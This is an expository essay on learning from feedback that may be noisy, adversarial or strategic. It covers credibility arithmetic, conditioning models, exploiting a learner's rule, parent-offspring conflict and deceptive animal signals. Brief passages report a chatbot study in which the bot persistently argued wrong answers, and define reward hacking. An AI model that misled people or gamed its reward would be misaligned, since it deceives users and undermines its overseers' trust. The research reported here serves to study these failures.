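# Learning from feedback that may be strategic rather than honest

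## What makes feedback honest, noisy, adversarial or strategic?

In learning from feedback, an animal, a person or a computer program (the learner) changes its behaviour in response to signals about how that behaviour turned out. The signal may be a pellet of food, a mark on an essay, a customer's rating, or the label "cat" on a photograph used to train an image classifier. Such signals are often unreliable, because whoever or whatever produces them (the source) may make mistakes, want the learner to fail, or have something to gain from what the learner comes to believe. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have separate theories of such learning, but most of these theories assume that the signal is accurate.

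A tutor who charges by the lesson comments on each of a pupil's exercises, and the pupil uses the comments to decide what to practise and whether to continue the lessons. The tutor earns more if the pupil continues, so praise may mean that the exercise was good or that the tutor expects a discouraged pupil to quit. "You are nearly there" may earn the tutor more than either "you have mastered this" or "you never will". The tutor need not be a crook to comment this way. An honest tutor paid on the same terms would make many of the same comments, so a pupil who hears only the comments cannot tell from any one of them whether the tutor is being honest or strategic.

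### Outcomes and reports of outcomes

Researchers use "feedback" for two different things. Some feedback is itself the outcome that matters to the learner, such as the food a rat gets for pressing a lever or the sting a child gets from touching a wasp. Other feedback is a report about an outcome, such as a label, a rating or praise. Only a report can be false. A child who avoids wasps after being stung is not relying on what anyone else said.

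Definitions from education research tend to group sources of feedback that can have motives with sources that can't. *On doctor-patient relationship and feedback interventions* quotes the education researchers Hattie and Timperley, who define feedback as information that an agent provides about someone's performance and give "teacher, peer, book, parent, self, experience" as examples of agents. *Let Me Teach You* (2023), which collects pedagogical definitions of feedback with language models in mind, lists one that includes any message generated in response to a learner's action and another that requires an intent to improve learning. Under the stricter definition, a tutor's self-interested flattery doesn't count as feedback. That may suit a theory of good teaching, but it doesn't help the pupil, who has to decide what to learn from the comment without being able to inspect the tutor's intent.

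An outcome cannot be false, but someone may have arranged it to mislead. A card sharp who lets a newcomer win the first few hands pays out real money, and the newcomer draws the conclusion the sharp wanted. Reports can mislead in this way too, and they can also be false.

### Two assumptions that usually travel together

Theorists who take feedback at face value make two assumptions. The first is truth, meaning that the feedback matches what happened. The second is independence, meaning that how the feedback is produced does not depend on how the learner will use it. A good thermometer satisfies both, which may be why they are easy to confuse, but either can fail without the other. A thermometer with a slipped scale gives false readings, but the error does not depend on how anyone will use them.

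The rectangle game, a laboratory task from cognitive science, illustrates the opposite failure, in which feedback is true but depends on the learner. A learner guesses the size and location of a rectangle from clues that someone else provides. *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026) adapted the game to test how well people reason from clues given by providers with different intentions. Suppose each clue is a point inside the rectangle. If the learner knows that the provider chose the points to help, two points at opposite corners fix the rectangle exactly. If the same points had been picked at random, they would show only that the rectangle is at least that big. A provider who wants the learner to fail can give two points close together near the middle. Both clues are true, but a learner who assumes the provider is helping will guess a rectangle that is far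 too small.

A source can therefore hide the truth without saying anything false. In *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues list three options for a sender who wants to conceal the truth: give false information, steer the receiver towards a false conclusion, or give little or no relevant information. The tutor can praise a bad exercise, set only exercises that the pupil already does well and praise those truthfully, or say "interesting". A pupil who checked whether each comment was true would detect only the false praise.

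### Five kinds of source

What drives the feedback differs from source to source, and five kinds cover most of the cases that theorists discuss.

Nature produces outcomes without regard to the learner. Those outcomes can be very hard to interpret, but once a farmer has worked out when the frosts come, his knowing it doesn't change when they come.

A noisy source makes errors that do not depend on anyone's aims, such as those caused by a tired examiner or a smudged form. Feedback is honest if it states either the true outcome or the source's true judgement, so an honest source can still be noisy. Perfors (2025), in *Information and Misinformation*, distinguishes misinformation, which is false but which the provider believes, from disinformation, which the provider knows to be false. Someone who passes on misinformation is therefore an honest source who makes errors. Those errors may not cancel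 out. An examiner with a sincere but mistaken theory of grammar will be wrong in the same direction every time, so asking him again will not correct the error.

A helpful teacher wants the learner to succeed and chooses the feedback accordingly. This breaks independence, in the learner's favour, and it is easy to overlook because nothing goes wrong. Researchers sometimes assume such sources outright. *Social Inference May Guide Early Lexical Learning* presents a model of how infants learn words from different speakers, and to keep the problem simple the modellers exclude knowledgeable speakers who deceive on purpose; every speaker is at least minimally helpful. For infants that seems a fair simplification. (Wanting to help is not the same as helping. In a large meta-analysis, the psychologists Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback interventions improved performance on average but lowered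 it in over a third of cases.)

In the strict sense, an adversarial source chooses whatever feedback is worst for the learner. Few real sources pursue only that goal, and theorists use the assumption mostly as a stress test. The adversary does not need to know the truth. *Deception in Social Learning* (Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues, 2021) drops the common assumption in social learning theory that agents exchange information unselfishly. In its network of communicating agents, some try to drive everyone's beliefs to the wrong hypothesis without knowing which hypothesis is right, while behaving enough like the others to blend in. If these agents have information about how the network operates, they can always distort the evidence in a way that deceives the network, whichever hypothesis is true.

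A strategic source has a goal of its own and reports whatever serves that goal, given how the learner will respond. The tutor may be one. He will tell the pupil the truth when his income and her progress align, but he may not when they conflict. Helpful teachers, whose goal is the learner's success, and adversaries, whose goal is the learner's loss, then look like the two ends of a scale, and most people who give feedback for a living are somewhere in between.

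It can be hard to tell from the feedback alone which kind of source produced it. This is also true of labelers, the people who rate or classify items to produce training data. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) separates spammers, who answer at random and make no effort, from adversaries, who give wrong answers on purpose. Spammers can be found by looking at each labeler's confusion matrix, a table of how often the labeler gives each answer for each true class, because their answers are unrelated to the item. The table also exposes a determined adversary, whose errors are too regular to be careless mistakes. But a labeler who answers truthfully except in the few cases where a false answer benefits them would look much like an honest labeler who is occasionally careless.

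### What a report is worth

How far a report should change the learner's mind depends on the source's credibility, the probability that its report is true. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* (Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, 2026) describes an experiment in which this calculation is simple. Participants repeatedly chose between two lotteries, one of which paid on 75% of trials and the other on 25%. They never saw directly whether they had won, but received a report from one of three computerised "feedback agents". They knew beforehand that these agents gave true reports on 100%, 75% and 50% of trials.

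A simpler version has one lottery, which is either good (it pays 75% of the time) or bad (25%), with even odds beforehand. The learner plays once and the source reports "reward". Either the lottery paid and the report is true, or it did not pay and the report is false. The source's credibility, *c*, is the probability that its report is true. If the lottery is good, the probability of hearing "reward" is 0.75*c* + 0.25(1 − *c*). If it is bad, the probability is 0.25*c* + 0.75(1 − *c*). Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given evidence, divides the first figure by the sum of the two. The sum is 1, so the probability that the lottery is good is 0.25 + 0.5*c*.

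| Credibility of the source | Probability that the lottery is good after "reward" | After "no reward" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

At credibility 1, a report is as informative as seeing the outcome. At 0.75, it provides less than half as much evidence, because two "reward" reports on separate plays give odds of 25 to 9 that the lottery is good, slightly below the 3 to 1 from a single report by a perfectly honest source. At 0.5, the learner should ignore the source, though participants in the main experiment did not quite do so.

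The source in the bottom row, which always lies, moves the learner exactly as far as a source that never lies, but in the opposite direction. Experimenters have used both reversed and random feedback on people. *Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task* uses "biased feedback" for the reversed kind, where a correct response is marked "incorrect", and "fake feedback" for random verdicts unrelated to the response. Fake feedback carries no information, like the coin-tossing source in the third row. A learner who knows that feedback is reversed can get as much information from it as from true feedback.

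That last condition is demanding. Imagine a learner who thinks it equally likely that the source always tells the truth and that it always lies. For this learner the average credibility is 0.5 and a report changes nothing. However long a run of "reward" reports gets, a good lottery with an honest source and a bad lottery with a liar remain equally likely. The learner can tell which it is by also seeing the real outcome of a single play. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a similar dependence on outside checks when people discussed two-option questions with a chatbot that always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded them 48% of the time when they were not shown the correct answers afterwards, and 21% when they were. Anyone who had recognised the pattern could have answered correctly by picking the other option.

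Inverting a liar's reports also works only while the liar is unaware of it. Once the liar finds out, it can deceive the learner by telling the truth. The learner will presumably notice and stop inverting, and then lying works again. If the two have exactly opposed goals, the only equilibrium is one where the reports carry no information, which in the lottery example means a credibility of 0.5. So the most damaging source for a learner who knows its credibility is one that is right half the time, not one that always lies.

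Strategic sources are also difficult because a single number does not describe them. Vidal-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that their agents lied at random and without a motive. They point out that such an agent is statistically equivalent to one that mixes truth with guesswork. For example, an agent that tells the truth on 75% of trials is right as often as an honest reporter who sees the outcome half the time and tosses a coin otherwise. They contrast this with a used-car seller, who has a motive for calling a bad car excellent that the buyer can take into account.

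In the lottery example, suppose the owner makes the reports and wants people to keep playing. He always says "reward" when there was one, and he says it half the time when there was none. Across good and bad lotteries together, his reports are true 75% of the time, as in the second row of the table. But after "reward", the probability that the lottery is good is now about 0.58, compared with 0.625 in the table. After "no reward" it is 0.25, the same as with a perfectly honest source, because the owner never says "no reward" when there was one. A player who knew only that the owner is right three times out of four would trust the good news too much and the bad news too little.

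Even this formula makes the owner too mechanical. It keeps the independence assumption by treating *c* as a constant, but he could raise his rate of false rewards if players became more gullible and lower it if they grew suspicious. Outside the laboratory, nobody announces the source's habits in advance, either. *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025) uses a task closer to that situation, in which participants meet several types of source, including ones that lie and ones with biased reporting, and have to learn which is which.

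### When the learner changes the feedback

In all of these cases the problem starts with the source, but a learner can also distort feedback by influencing whatever produces it. A pupil who looks crushed at every criticism will soon hear less of it, even from an unpaid tutor with no financial reason to please them. The tutor's comments then reflect the quality of the exercises less accurately, though the pupil probably did not intend this. Computer programs that learn from automated scores can similarly make those scores less accurate, a failure engineers call reward hacking.

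The learner's influence can spoil feedback even when it is true. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) describes a hypothetical coma patient, Chris, for whom tests of brain activity predict a poor outcome. The doctors believe the prediction and withdraw life support, and Chris dies. The prediction would have come true whether or not Chris could have recovered with continued treatment. Nobody lied, and the feedback is an actual outcome rather than someone's report. But the death cannot test the prediction, because the prediction helped cause it.

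Some of these patients would have died anyway. Mertens calls the prophecy "operative" in that case, since it changed only how the outcome came about, and "transformative" where it changed the outcome itself. Doctors have difficulty telling the two apart in hindsight. They receive no error signal, and their accurate predictions look like proof of good practice, so a mistaken rule can survive for a long time and even spread. A sound warning can also look like a mistake. A woman who tests positive for a BRCA mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer, may have both breasts removed and never develop the disease. Anyone who scored the warning by that outcome would count it as a false alarm.

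The remedy depends on which failure the learner faces. If the source has an aim, the learner can discount its reports, change how it earns its money, or find another source. None of these would help Chris's doctors, because a more scrupulous neurologist with the same tests would make the same prognosis and see the same death. The doctors lack outcomes that their own prediction did not affect, such as those of patients who stayed on life support despite a poor prognosis, and collecting such outcomes raises ethical problems.

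The learner also can't count on practice to correct the feedback. A pupil who works hard for an unreliable tutor's praise will get better at earning it, but the praise will still be unreliable. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), which deals with artificial systems that learn without outside input, makes this point about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Reinforcement learning corrects the program's behaviour according to the feedback it receives, but never corrects the feedback itself.

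## Where do theories of animal learning assume honest feedback?

The idea that a learner should adjust to its rewards without questioning them is older than computers and comes from psychologists' experiments on dogs, cats and rats. In classical conditioning, which the physiologist Ivan Pavlov made famous, an animal learns that one event predicts another. If food repeatedly follows a bell, a dog starts to salivate at the bell. The food arrives whatever the dog does. In operant conditioning, which B. F. Skinner specialised in, the food depends on the animal's behaviour, as when a rat presses a lever for a pellet. Operant conditioning builds on the law of effect, which Edward Thorndike drew from experiments with cats in the 1890s. Under this law, animals tend to repeat actions that had satisfying results and drop actions that had unpleasant ones.

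Rescorla's *Pavlovian Conditioning* describes an experiment showing that an animal does not always learn to associate events that occur together. Two groups of rats received the same shocks during a tone, but one group also received shocks at the same rate when the tone was off. The rats shocked only during the tone learned to fear it. The others did not, since the tone gave them no information about when shocks would come. Whoever controls the shocks can therefore make the tone uninformative by adding shocks when it is off, without changing what happens while it sounds.

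### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, put learning of this kind into a formula. Each signal has an associative strength, *V*, which is roughly how strongly the animal expects the outcome after that signal. On each trial it changes by

Δ*V* = *k*(λ − *V*)

where λ stands for the outcome received (strictly, the highest strength that this outcome can support), *V* for the outcome predicted, and *k* for a learning rate between 0 and 1. The original version splits *k* into one factor for the signal and one for the outcome. Suppose that a bell starts at 0, that one pellet follows it each time (λ = 1), and that *k* is 0.2.

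| Trial | Predicted | Received | Error | Change | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.128 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.488 | 1 | 0.512 | 0.102 | 0.590 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 1 | 0.410 | 0.082 | 0.672 |

The animal learns most when the pellet is most surprising. If the pellets stop, λ becomes 0 and the prediction falls by a fifth on every trial.

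When two signals appear together, the animal compares the outcome with the sum of their strengths, and each strength changes by *k* times that shared error. This explains blocking, which Kamin reported in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967). If a light precedes a shock for ten trials, the light's strength reaches 0.89. If a tone then accompanies the light for five more trials, the tone reaches only about 0.05, because the light already predicts nearly all of the shock and leaves little error. In a rat that skipped the first ten trials, the tone would reach 0.46 over the same five trials.

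Blocking is less dependable than textbooks suggest. *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reports 15 experiments that failed to produce it. Soto replied that existing theory already specifies when blocking should occur, depending on whether the two signals reach the same sense. *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* (Maes, Krypotos and colleagues, 2018) takes up his objection. In *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning* (2003), Rescorla himself called the rule oversimplified and in many ways demonstrably wrong. But these disputes are about how an animal uses the outcome. The rival Pearce-Hall model, in which surprise changes how fast a signal gains strength, also starts from λ.

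Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed, extends the rule to sequences. Here the learner does not wait for the end of a trial. At each moment it compares its last prediction with the reward that has just arrived plus its prediction for what is still to come:

Δ*V*(now) = *k*[*r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)]

The reward is *r*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a light comes on, then a tone, then a pellet arrives, with *k* at 0.2 and γ at 1. On the first trial, the tone's value rises to 0.2 and the light's stays at 0. On the second trial, the light leads to something worth 0.2, so the light's value rises to 0.04, then to about 0.10 on the third. Value moves backwards from the pellet to the earliest sign of it.

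### The outcome term

In both formulas, the assumption of honest feedback is in the outcome term, λ or *r*. The learner accepts this value from outside, and neither formula has a term for credibility or for who delivered the pellet and why. Rescorla's earlier article describes learning in such theories as closing the gap between "the actual state of the world" and the animal's picture of it, which is fair as long as the outcome shows the actual state of the world.

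A pellet can't be false, so what matters for the rat is that the next λ doesn't depend on the rat's present *V* or *k*. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) make this assumption explicit when they describe the standard theory, in which a learning problem consists of a fixed experience of reward in an environment with given contingencies.

The assumption that feedback is true entered when psychologists applied the law of effect to people. Kluger and DeNisi's *Feedback Interventions* recounts that Thorndike equated positive feedback with reinforcement and negative feedback with punishment. This treats a teacher's "well done" like a food pellet given to an animal, although the praise might be false. Thorndike did notice that school grades can impede learning, but he thought this was because grades compare pupils with one another and give little detail, not because of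 the grader's motives.

Psychologists may even want a laboratory rat to form a wrong expectation, but they usually fix the feedback schedule before the experiment begins. The feedback is independent in the sense that the rule producing it does not change in response to what the rat learns. In Kamin's procedure, the shock follows the warning signal regardless of what the animal does. In an operant experiment, the pellet depends on the lever press, but the rule connecting them stays the same, and the rat cannot change it by becoming more confident. Some schedules do respond to learning. Some experimenters move an animal to the next phase only once it performs well enough, and a trainer who shapes behaviour step by step demands more as the animal improves. Even in these cases, theorists usually use the same formula to describe how the animal learns.

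### Small rewards before a large loss

Suppose a researcher wants to catch a wild pigeon to put a numbered ring on its leg, and means it no harm. Every day she scatters grain around and inside an open cage. Eating the grain has a value of 1 to the pigeon, and being captured has a value of −20. The pigeon will always eat the grain outside, but it steps into the cage only when *V*, the value it predicts for the place, is above 0.8.

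With *k* at 0.2, the prediction reaches 0.83 after eight days. On the ninth day the pigeon walks in, the door shuts, and the prediction drops to −3.3. The researcher releases the pigeon and goes back to scattering grain. After fourteen more days the prediction reaches 0.81, and she can catch the pigeon again. She can repeat this indefinitely, with the pigeon gaining 14 and losing 20 each round, because *V* is all the pigeon carries over from one day to the next.

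The grain was real, and the pigeon applied the rule correctly every day. By the eighth day its prediction error had fallen from 1 to 0.17. A small error normally means an animal has understood its surroundings, but here it means the pigeon is ready to be caught. Faster learning makes the pigeon easier to catch. With *k* at 0.5, it will enter the trap after three days of grain, and six days are enough to bring it back after each capture.

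The rule would protect the pigeon if capture days looked different. Pavlov found that if food follows a signal presented alone, but never follows it when a second signal is also present, the second signal comes to suppress salivation. The formula gives this second signal a negative strength. A red latch that appeared on the cage only on capture days would also acquire a negative strength, and the pigeon would learn to stay out when it saw the latch. Temporal-difference learning gives similar protection if the days before a capture have recognisable signs, because the loss would then spread back to those signs. So the researcher has to hide the latch and make the last day look like all the others.

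Real pigeons presumably remember more than one number. Pavlov showed a dog food without letting it eat, until the dog stopped salivating at the sight. Letting it eat some then restored the response very quickly, so the original learning had survived. A pigeon might likewise remember a capture through fourteen days of grain, but it isn't clear that this helps, because it might also remember the grain after the capture.

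### Bayesian animals in a changing world

A more serious reply is that animals don't assume the world is fixed. Courville, Gordon and colleagues (2003), in *Model Uncertainty in Classical Conditioning*, point out that traditional accounts fit their parameters within a single fixed model of how rewards arrive. Courville, Daw and Touretzky (2006), in *Bayesian theories of conditioning in a changing world*, proposed that an animal estimates both the probability that food will follow the bell and how fast that probability is changing. A surprising outcome is evidence of fast change, so the animal gives old experience less weight and learns faster from what comes next, which corresponds to a higher *k* in the simpler rule.

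This accounts for some odd findings. Rats that first experience a signal with a weak shock are slow to learn when the same signal is later followed by a stronger one. They learn quickly again if the experimenter inserts some trials with no shock between the two phases, which Courville and colleagues attribute to the rats noticing from the missing shocks that something had changed. Blocking also weakens if the experimenter switches from a foot shock to a dunking in ice water when introducing the new signal. Someone who wanted to exploit a learner could begin with a mild harm to slow its learning about a worse one, though the experimenters had no such aim.

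The partial reinforcement effect is even more useful to a source that intends to stop giving rewards. Once the food stops, an animal that received it after only half of the signals goes on responding for longer than one that received it every time. The Bayesian explanation is that the change is harder to detect. A single omission is surprising if food has followed every signal, but if it has followed a random half of them, three omissions in a row will happen by chance one time in eight. Courville and colleagues caution that several factors contribute to the effect, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

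An animal like this can cope with unreliable and shifting rewards, but it doesn't allow for the possibility that their source has an aim. In Courville and colleagues' model, hidden causes produce the patterns of signals and rewards. These causes switch on at random, and the strengths of their effects drift at random, regardless of what the animal believes. The researcher at the cage, by contrast, shuts the door because the pigeon's prediction has passed 0.8. In a related model by Kakade and Dayan, signals compete to predict reward based on their estimated reliability, so the cage would rate as highly reliable until the day the door shuts.

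Treating the capture as a change in the world could even make the pigeon easier to catch a second time. The shock would raise its learning rate, so the grain on the following days would bring it back sooner, as it did when *k* was 0.5. A pigeon that tracked its own uncertainty might stay out because of it, but that would depend on how it weighs grain against risk, which a theory of prediction alone does not cover.

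Bayes' rule allows for a hidden cause with a purpose. A modeller could add one, and the animal would then have to estimate what the source wants and how it will respond to being found out. This would make inference harder to compute. Courville and colleagues note that exact inference becomes intractable as modellers drop simplifying assumptions, and they had dropped only the assumption that the world doesn't change.

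### What a trainer cannot teach

A trainer is also limited by what the animal is disposed to learn. In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. Radiation or a lithium injection then made some of the rats ill, while others received a foot shock. When the experimenters tested the taste separately from the light and noise, the ill rats had a much stronger aversion to the taste, while the shocked rats had a much stronger aversion to the light and noise.

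*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) explains that the experiment had no control groups, so illness might simply have made the rats wary of any new taste for a while. Domjan and his student Van Miller addressed this objection in 1981. They gave each rat a single training trial and made sure every conditioned rat experienced both shock and illness, only one of which followed the signal. Rats almost completely stopped drinking when the light had been paired with shock or the taste with illness. The other two pairings produced no sign of learning.

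So a source that can deliver only shocks will have trouble teaching a rat to avoid a flavour. Honest trainers face such limits too. Domjan recalls that Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner who trained raccoons, ducks, chickens and piglets for amusement parks, found that the animals' behaviour departed from the principles of operant conditioning in many ways.

These limits protect an animal from some false lessons but make others easier to teach. The sweet water in these experiments was harmless. The rats fell ill because experimenters had irradiated or injected them, but they blamed the taste, which would have been sensible if the food had been bad. One trial was enough to teach a false lesson that fitted their disposition. Rats can learn such an aversion even when the illness comes four to six hours after the taste, so a deceiver would not have to make them ill immediately.

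### Why the assumption is usually safe

An animal can reasonably treat most outcomes as honest feedback. Ho and colleagues suggest that some experiences are innately rewarding or aversive because they reliably indicate a gain or loss in fitness. Honey is rich in calories, for example, and bee stings cause swelling and sometimes infection. The animal still has to learn where to find honey and how to get it, because forests burn and ponds dry up within its lifetime. These changes don't happen in response to what the animal has come to rely on.

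Suspicion, on the other hand, slows learning even when the feedback is honest. If the pigeon halved its learning rate to 0.1 as a precaution, it would need sixteen days instead of eight to trust any new feeding place, including places with no cage. The precaution wouldn't keep it out of the cage either, because the researcher would only have to scatter grain for another eight days.

Dishonest feedback comes mostly from other living things. An anglerfish's lure works because small wriggling objects are usually food. Parents reward and punish their young, and the biologist Robert Trivers argued that natural selection should make the young resist some of this training. According to Ho and colleagues, evaluative feedback between people works best when the learner treats it as information about an action rather than as a reward to maximise.

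## Why would natural selection make animals resist training by others?

A young animal's first trainers are usually its parents, who have better reasons to be honest than most sources do. The offspring carries half of each parent's genes, so a parent that misleads it into an early death also reduces the spread of its own genes. Robert Trivers nonetheless argued in 1974 that parents are strategic sources, because the offspring's behaviour that best spreads a parent's genes is not always what best spreads the offspring's own.

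### Trivers's arithmetic

The argument rests on relatedness, which is the chance that two animals share a particular gene through recent common descent. A parent is related by one half to each of its offspring, and so are full siblings to each other. An animal is related to itself by 1. Suppose that one offspring can help a full sibling, at a cost *C* to its own expected reproduction and with a benefit *B* to the sibling's. The parent has an equal stake in both, so it gains whenever *B* exceeds *C*. The helper bears its own loss in full but has only a half share in the sibling's gain, so it gains only when *B* exceeds 2*C*. With *C* at 10, three values of *B* give these results:

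| Benefit to the sibling | Net gain to the parent | Net gain to the helper |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| 15 | 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 | 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 |
| 25 | 12.5 − 5 = 7.5 | 12.5 − 10 = 2.5 |

When *B* is 8, neither gains from the help, and when it is 25, both do. At values between 10 and 20, such as 15, the parent gains but the helper loses. This range is wider if the two young have different fathers, because half-siblings are related by only a quarter. The helper then gains only when *B* exceeds 40, while the mother still gains whenever it exceeds 10.

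A mother who can train her young will therefore sometimes do best by training them against their own interests. Trivers concluded that an offspring cannot rely on its parents for "disinterested guidance", and that selection should have prepared it to resist some of their teaching and accept the rest. Both usually benefit when the offspring learns which berries are poisonous, and an offspring that ignored such lessons would die young. Trivers expected resistance mainly to lessons about how selfish or generous to be.

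Suppose a mother grooms her offspring each time it shares food, in the case where the offspring loses 2.5 by sharing. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the offspring will come to expect something good from sharing and will share more. If the grooming removes enough parasites to be worth more than 2.5, the offspring gains overall and has no reason to resist. It loses only if the grooming feels better than it is worth. Selection could then favour offspring that find grooming less rewarding, even if their learning rule stayed the same.

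Dridi and Akçay (2018), in *Learning to Cooperate*, model how rewards might evolve. Pairs of individuals repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each learns by trial and error from an inherited sense of how pleasant each outcome is, but their reproduction depends on the actual payoffs. The rewards that tended to be stable made mutual cooperation pleasant and being exploited unpleasant. A general pleasure in the partner's success evolved only under special conditions, while selfish rewards that led to constant exploitation also did well. The model doesn't test Trivers's argument because it doesn't include families, but it shows that selection can shape how rewarding a learner finds an outcome.

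### Teachers and moulders

Trivers distinguished teaching, which gives offspring something they can use for their own benefit, from moulding, which shapes their behaviour for the parent's benefit. He expected offspring to recognise that teaching is in their interest and so not to resist it. A parent who moulds therefore has a reason to pose as a teacher. "Share with your brother, you'll be glad of it one day" is good advice if the brother gains 25 and bad advice if he gains 15, and the child usually can't measure the brother's gain. Trivers also expected adults to hold and spread the view that bringing up children is mostly teaching.

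Offspring can also mislead their parents. A parent relies on its young's crying to tell when they are hungry, but an infant that has learned that crying brings food can also cry when it merely wants more than the parent would otherwise give. The parent is then the learner, and selection should favour parents that can tell the two kinds of crying apart.

Almost any family would seem to fit the theory of parent-offspring conflict. The gap between *C* and 2*C* shows where their interests diverge but not who will prevail, so obedience can be explained as the parent prevailing and defiance as the offspring prevailing. In *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, Godfray (1995) reported widespread dissatisfaction that the theory had provided few testable predictions. He was more hopeful about a then-recent shift towards models that predict how the conflict is resolved.

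Such models, including one of his own, have usually been about begging. A chick knows how hungry it is and the parent does not. If begging harms the chick, and extra food makes up for that harm only when the chick is hungry, begging can remain a fair guide to hunger even though every chick would like more food. Researchers can check whether hungrier chicks beg harder and whether parents respond by feeding them more, but this would test a prediction about the division of food, not about training. To test Trivers's claim about training, a researcher would need two lessons of similar difficulty, one that benefits the young animal and one that benefits only its relatives. Slower learning of the second lesson under the same rewards would support the claim.

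### What keeps signals worth heeding

The case for suspicion is stronger between unrelated animals than between parents and young, who share genes. In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed that biologists think of signals as ways to manipulate other animals rather than to inform them. *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* credits this view with opening up the subject but objects that it left the receiver passive. If manipulation harms receivers, selection should give them "sales resistance". Receivers can also insist on signals that benefit them. In many species a male must call to find a mate, and he rather than the female bears the risk of attracting predators.

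If the receivers of a signal would do better on average by ignoring it, selection should favour those that do, and the signal will then stop working for senders. So a signal that lasts will usually be worth heeding on average, which still leaves room for a good deal of lying. When sender and receiver want the same response, the sender has no reason to lie. When they want different responses, something has to make lying unprofitable, and the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that it was the cost of the signal. According to his handicap hypothesis, a weak animal cannot afford the display that a strong one can. (Economists study similar problems in reporting games between people.)

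In *Why not lie?*, Polnaszek and Stephens tested the effect of signalling effort with pairs of blue jays in adjacent cages. On each trial, red lights that only the sender could see showed whether the state was "true" or "false". The sender hopped onto one of two perches, one of which signalled "true", and the receiver then chose a perch on the same side or the opposite side. The receiver earned food only if its choice matched the state. In one treatment the sender was rewarded on the same terms, while in the other it did best if the receiver acted as though the state were true, whether or not it was. The experimenters set the effort of signalling by making the sender fly back and forth before it could use the perch.

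When the two birds had the same interests, senders were consistently honest, however much effort signalling took. When their interests conflicted, senders often signalled falsely if signalling took little effort, and much less often if it took a lot. Receivers followed the signals more when the signals were reliable, so they had learned from experience how far to trust the sender.

The payoffs explain why the cost had this effect. In the true state, a sender gains 1 if the receiver responds as if the state were true. In the false state, that response is worth *a* to the sender and the other response is worth *b*, so a successful lie gains *a* − *b*. The signal costs *c* in both states, so honesty is the sender's best policy if *c* lies between *a* − *b* and 1. Suppose a lie gains 0.6. If the signal costs 0.2, the sender still comes out 0.4 ahead by lying. If it costs 0.8, a lie loses 0.2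 while a true signal gains 0.2. If it costs 1.1, even a true signal loses 0.1, so the sender should stop signalling. If a lie gained as much as a true signal, no cost could deter lying without also deterring honest signals.

Számadó and Penn, in *Why does costly signalling evolve?*, praise the experiment but dispute that it supports Zahavi. He presented costly signals as a general explanation of honesty, whereas the jays were honest without any cost when their interests agreed. He also thought that receivers had to see the cost, and these receivers couldn't see the flights. Számadó and Penn argue that honesty depends on the cost a liar would face. If the experimenters had imposed a cost only on false signals, honest birds would have borne no cost and the system would have been just as honest. They add that the jays were trained to hop onto a perch for pellets, so the study is a proof of concept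 rather than a test of how signals evolve. That objection matters less for a question about learning, since these jays learned to lie when it benefited them.

The same point holds in more general models. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, calculate that an honest signal can have any cost at equilibrium, and can even benefit the sender apart from the response it gets. Polnaszek and Stephens (2015), in *Why are signals reliable?*, conclude that costs can be necessary for honesty, but not in all circumstances.

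Complete honesty may not be the likely result anyway. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which one animal may ask another for something that it may or may not need. When both fully and partly honest signalling were possible, evolution rarely led to the fully honest kind, which heavily burdens the signaller. It far more often led to a mixture in which the needy ask, some of the others ask too, and the donor sometimes refuses. A receiver in such a population should treat a request as evidence of need, but not as very strong evidence.

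### Discounting the caller or the call

Receivers that have learned to discount false signals still have to decide whether to discount a particular call or the individual making it. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth examined this in 1988 with wild vervet monkeys in Kenya. Vervets give a "wrr" call when they meet another group and a harsher "chutter" when the meeting turns aggressive. The researchers repeatedly played one monkey's wrr through a loudspeaker when no other group was near, and listeners gradually stopped responding. They then largely ignored the same monkey's chutter as well, although the two calls sound quite different.

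They did not ignore a chutter from a different monkey, and monkeys that had grown used to one animal's false leopard alarms did not discount its eagle alarms. So they seem to have judged a particular caller on a particular subject. This does not mean that they suspected a motive. The caller hadn't lied, and a monkey that raised false alarms because of poor eyesight would have lost credibility in the same way.

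A sender can escape this kind of discounting if its victims keep track of calls rather than callers. The fork-tailed drongo, a bird of southern Africa, follows other species as they forage and gives genuine alarm calls when a predator approaches. It also gives false alarms when another animal finds a large item of food, then takes the food when the animal flees. Flower (2014), in *Flexible alarm mimicry in drongos*, reports that theft provides 23% of the food drongos eat, by weight. Each drongo has between 9 and 32 types of alarm call. Of the 51 types drongos use in false alarms, 45 imitate other species.

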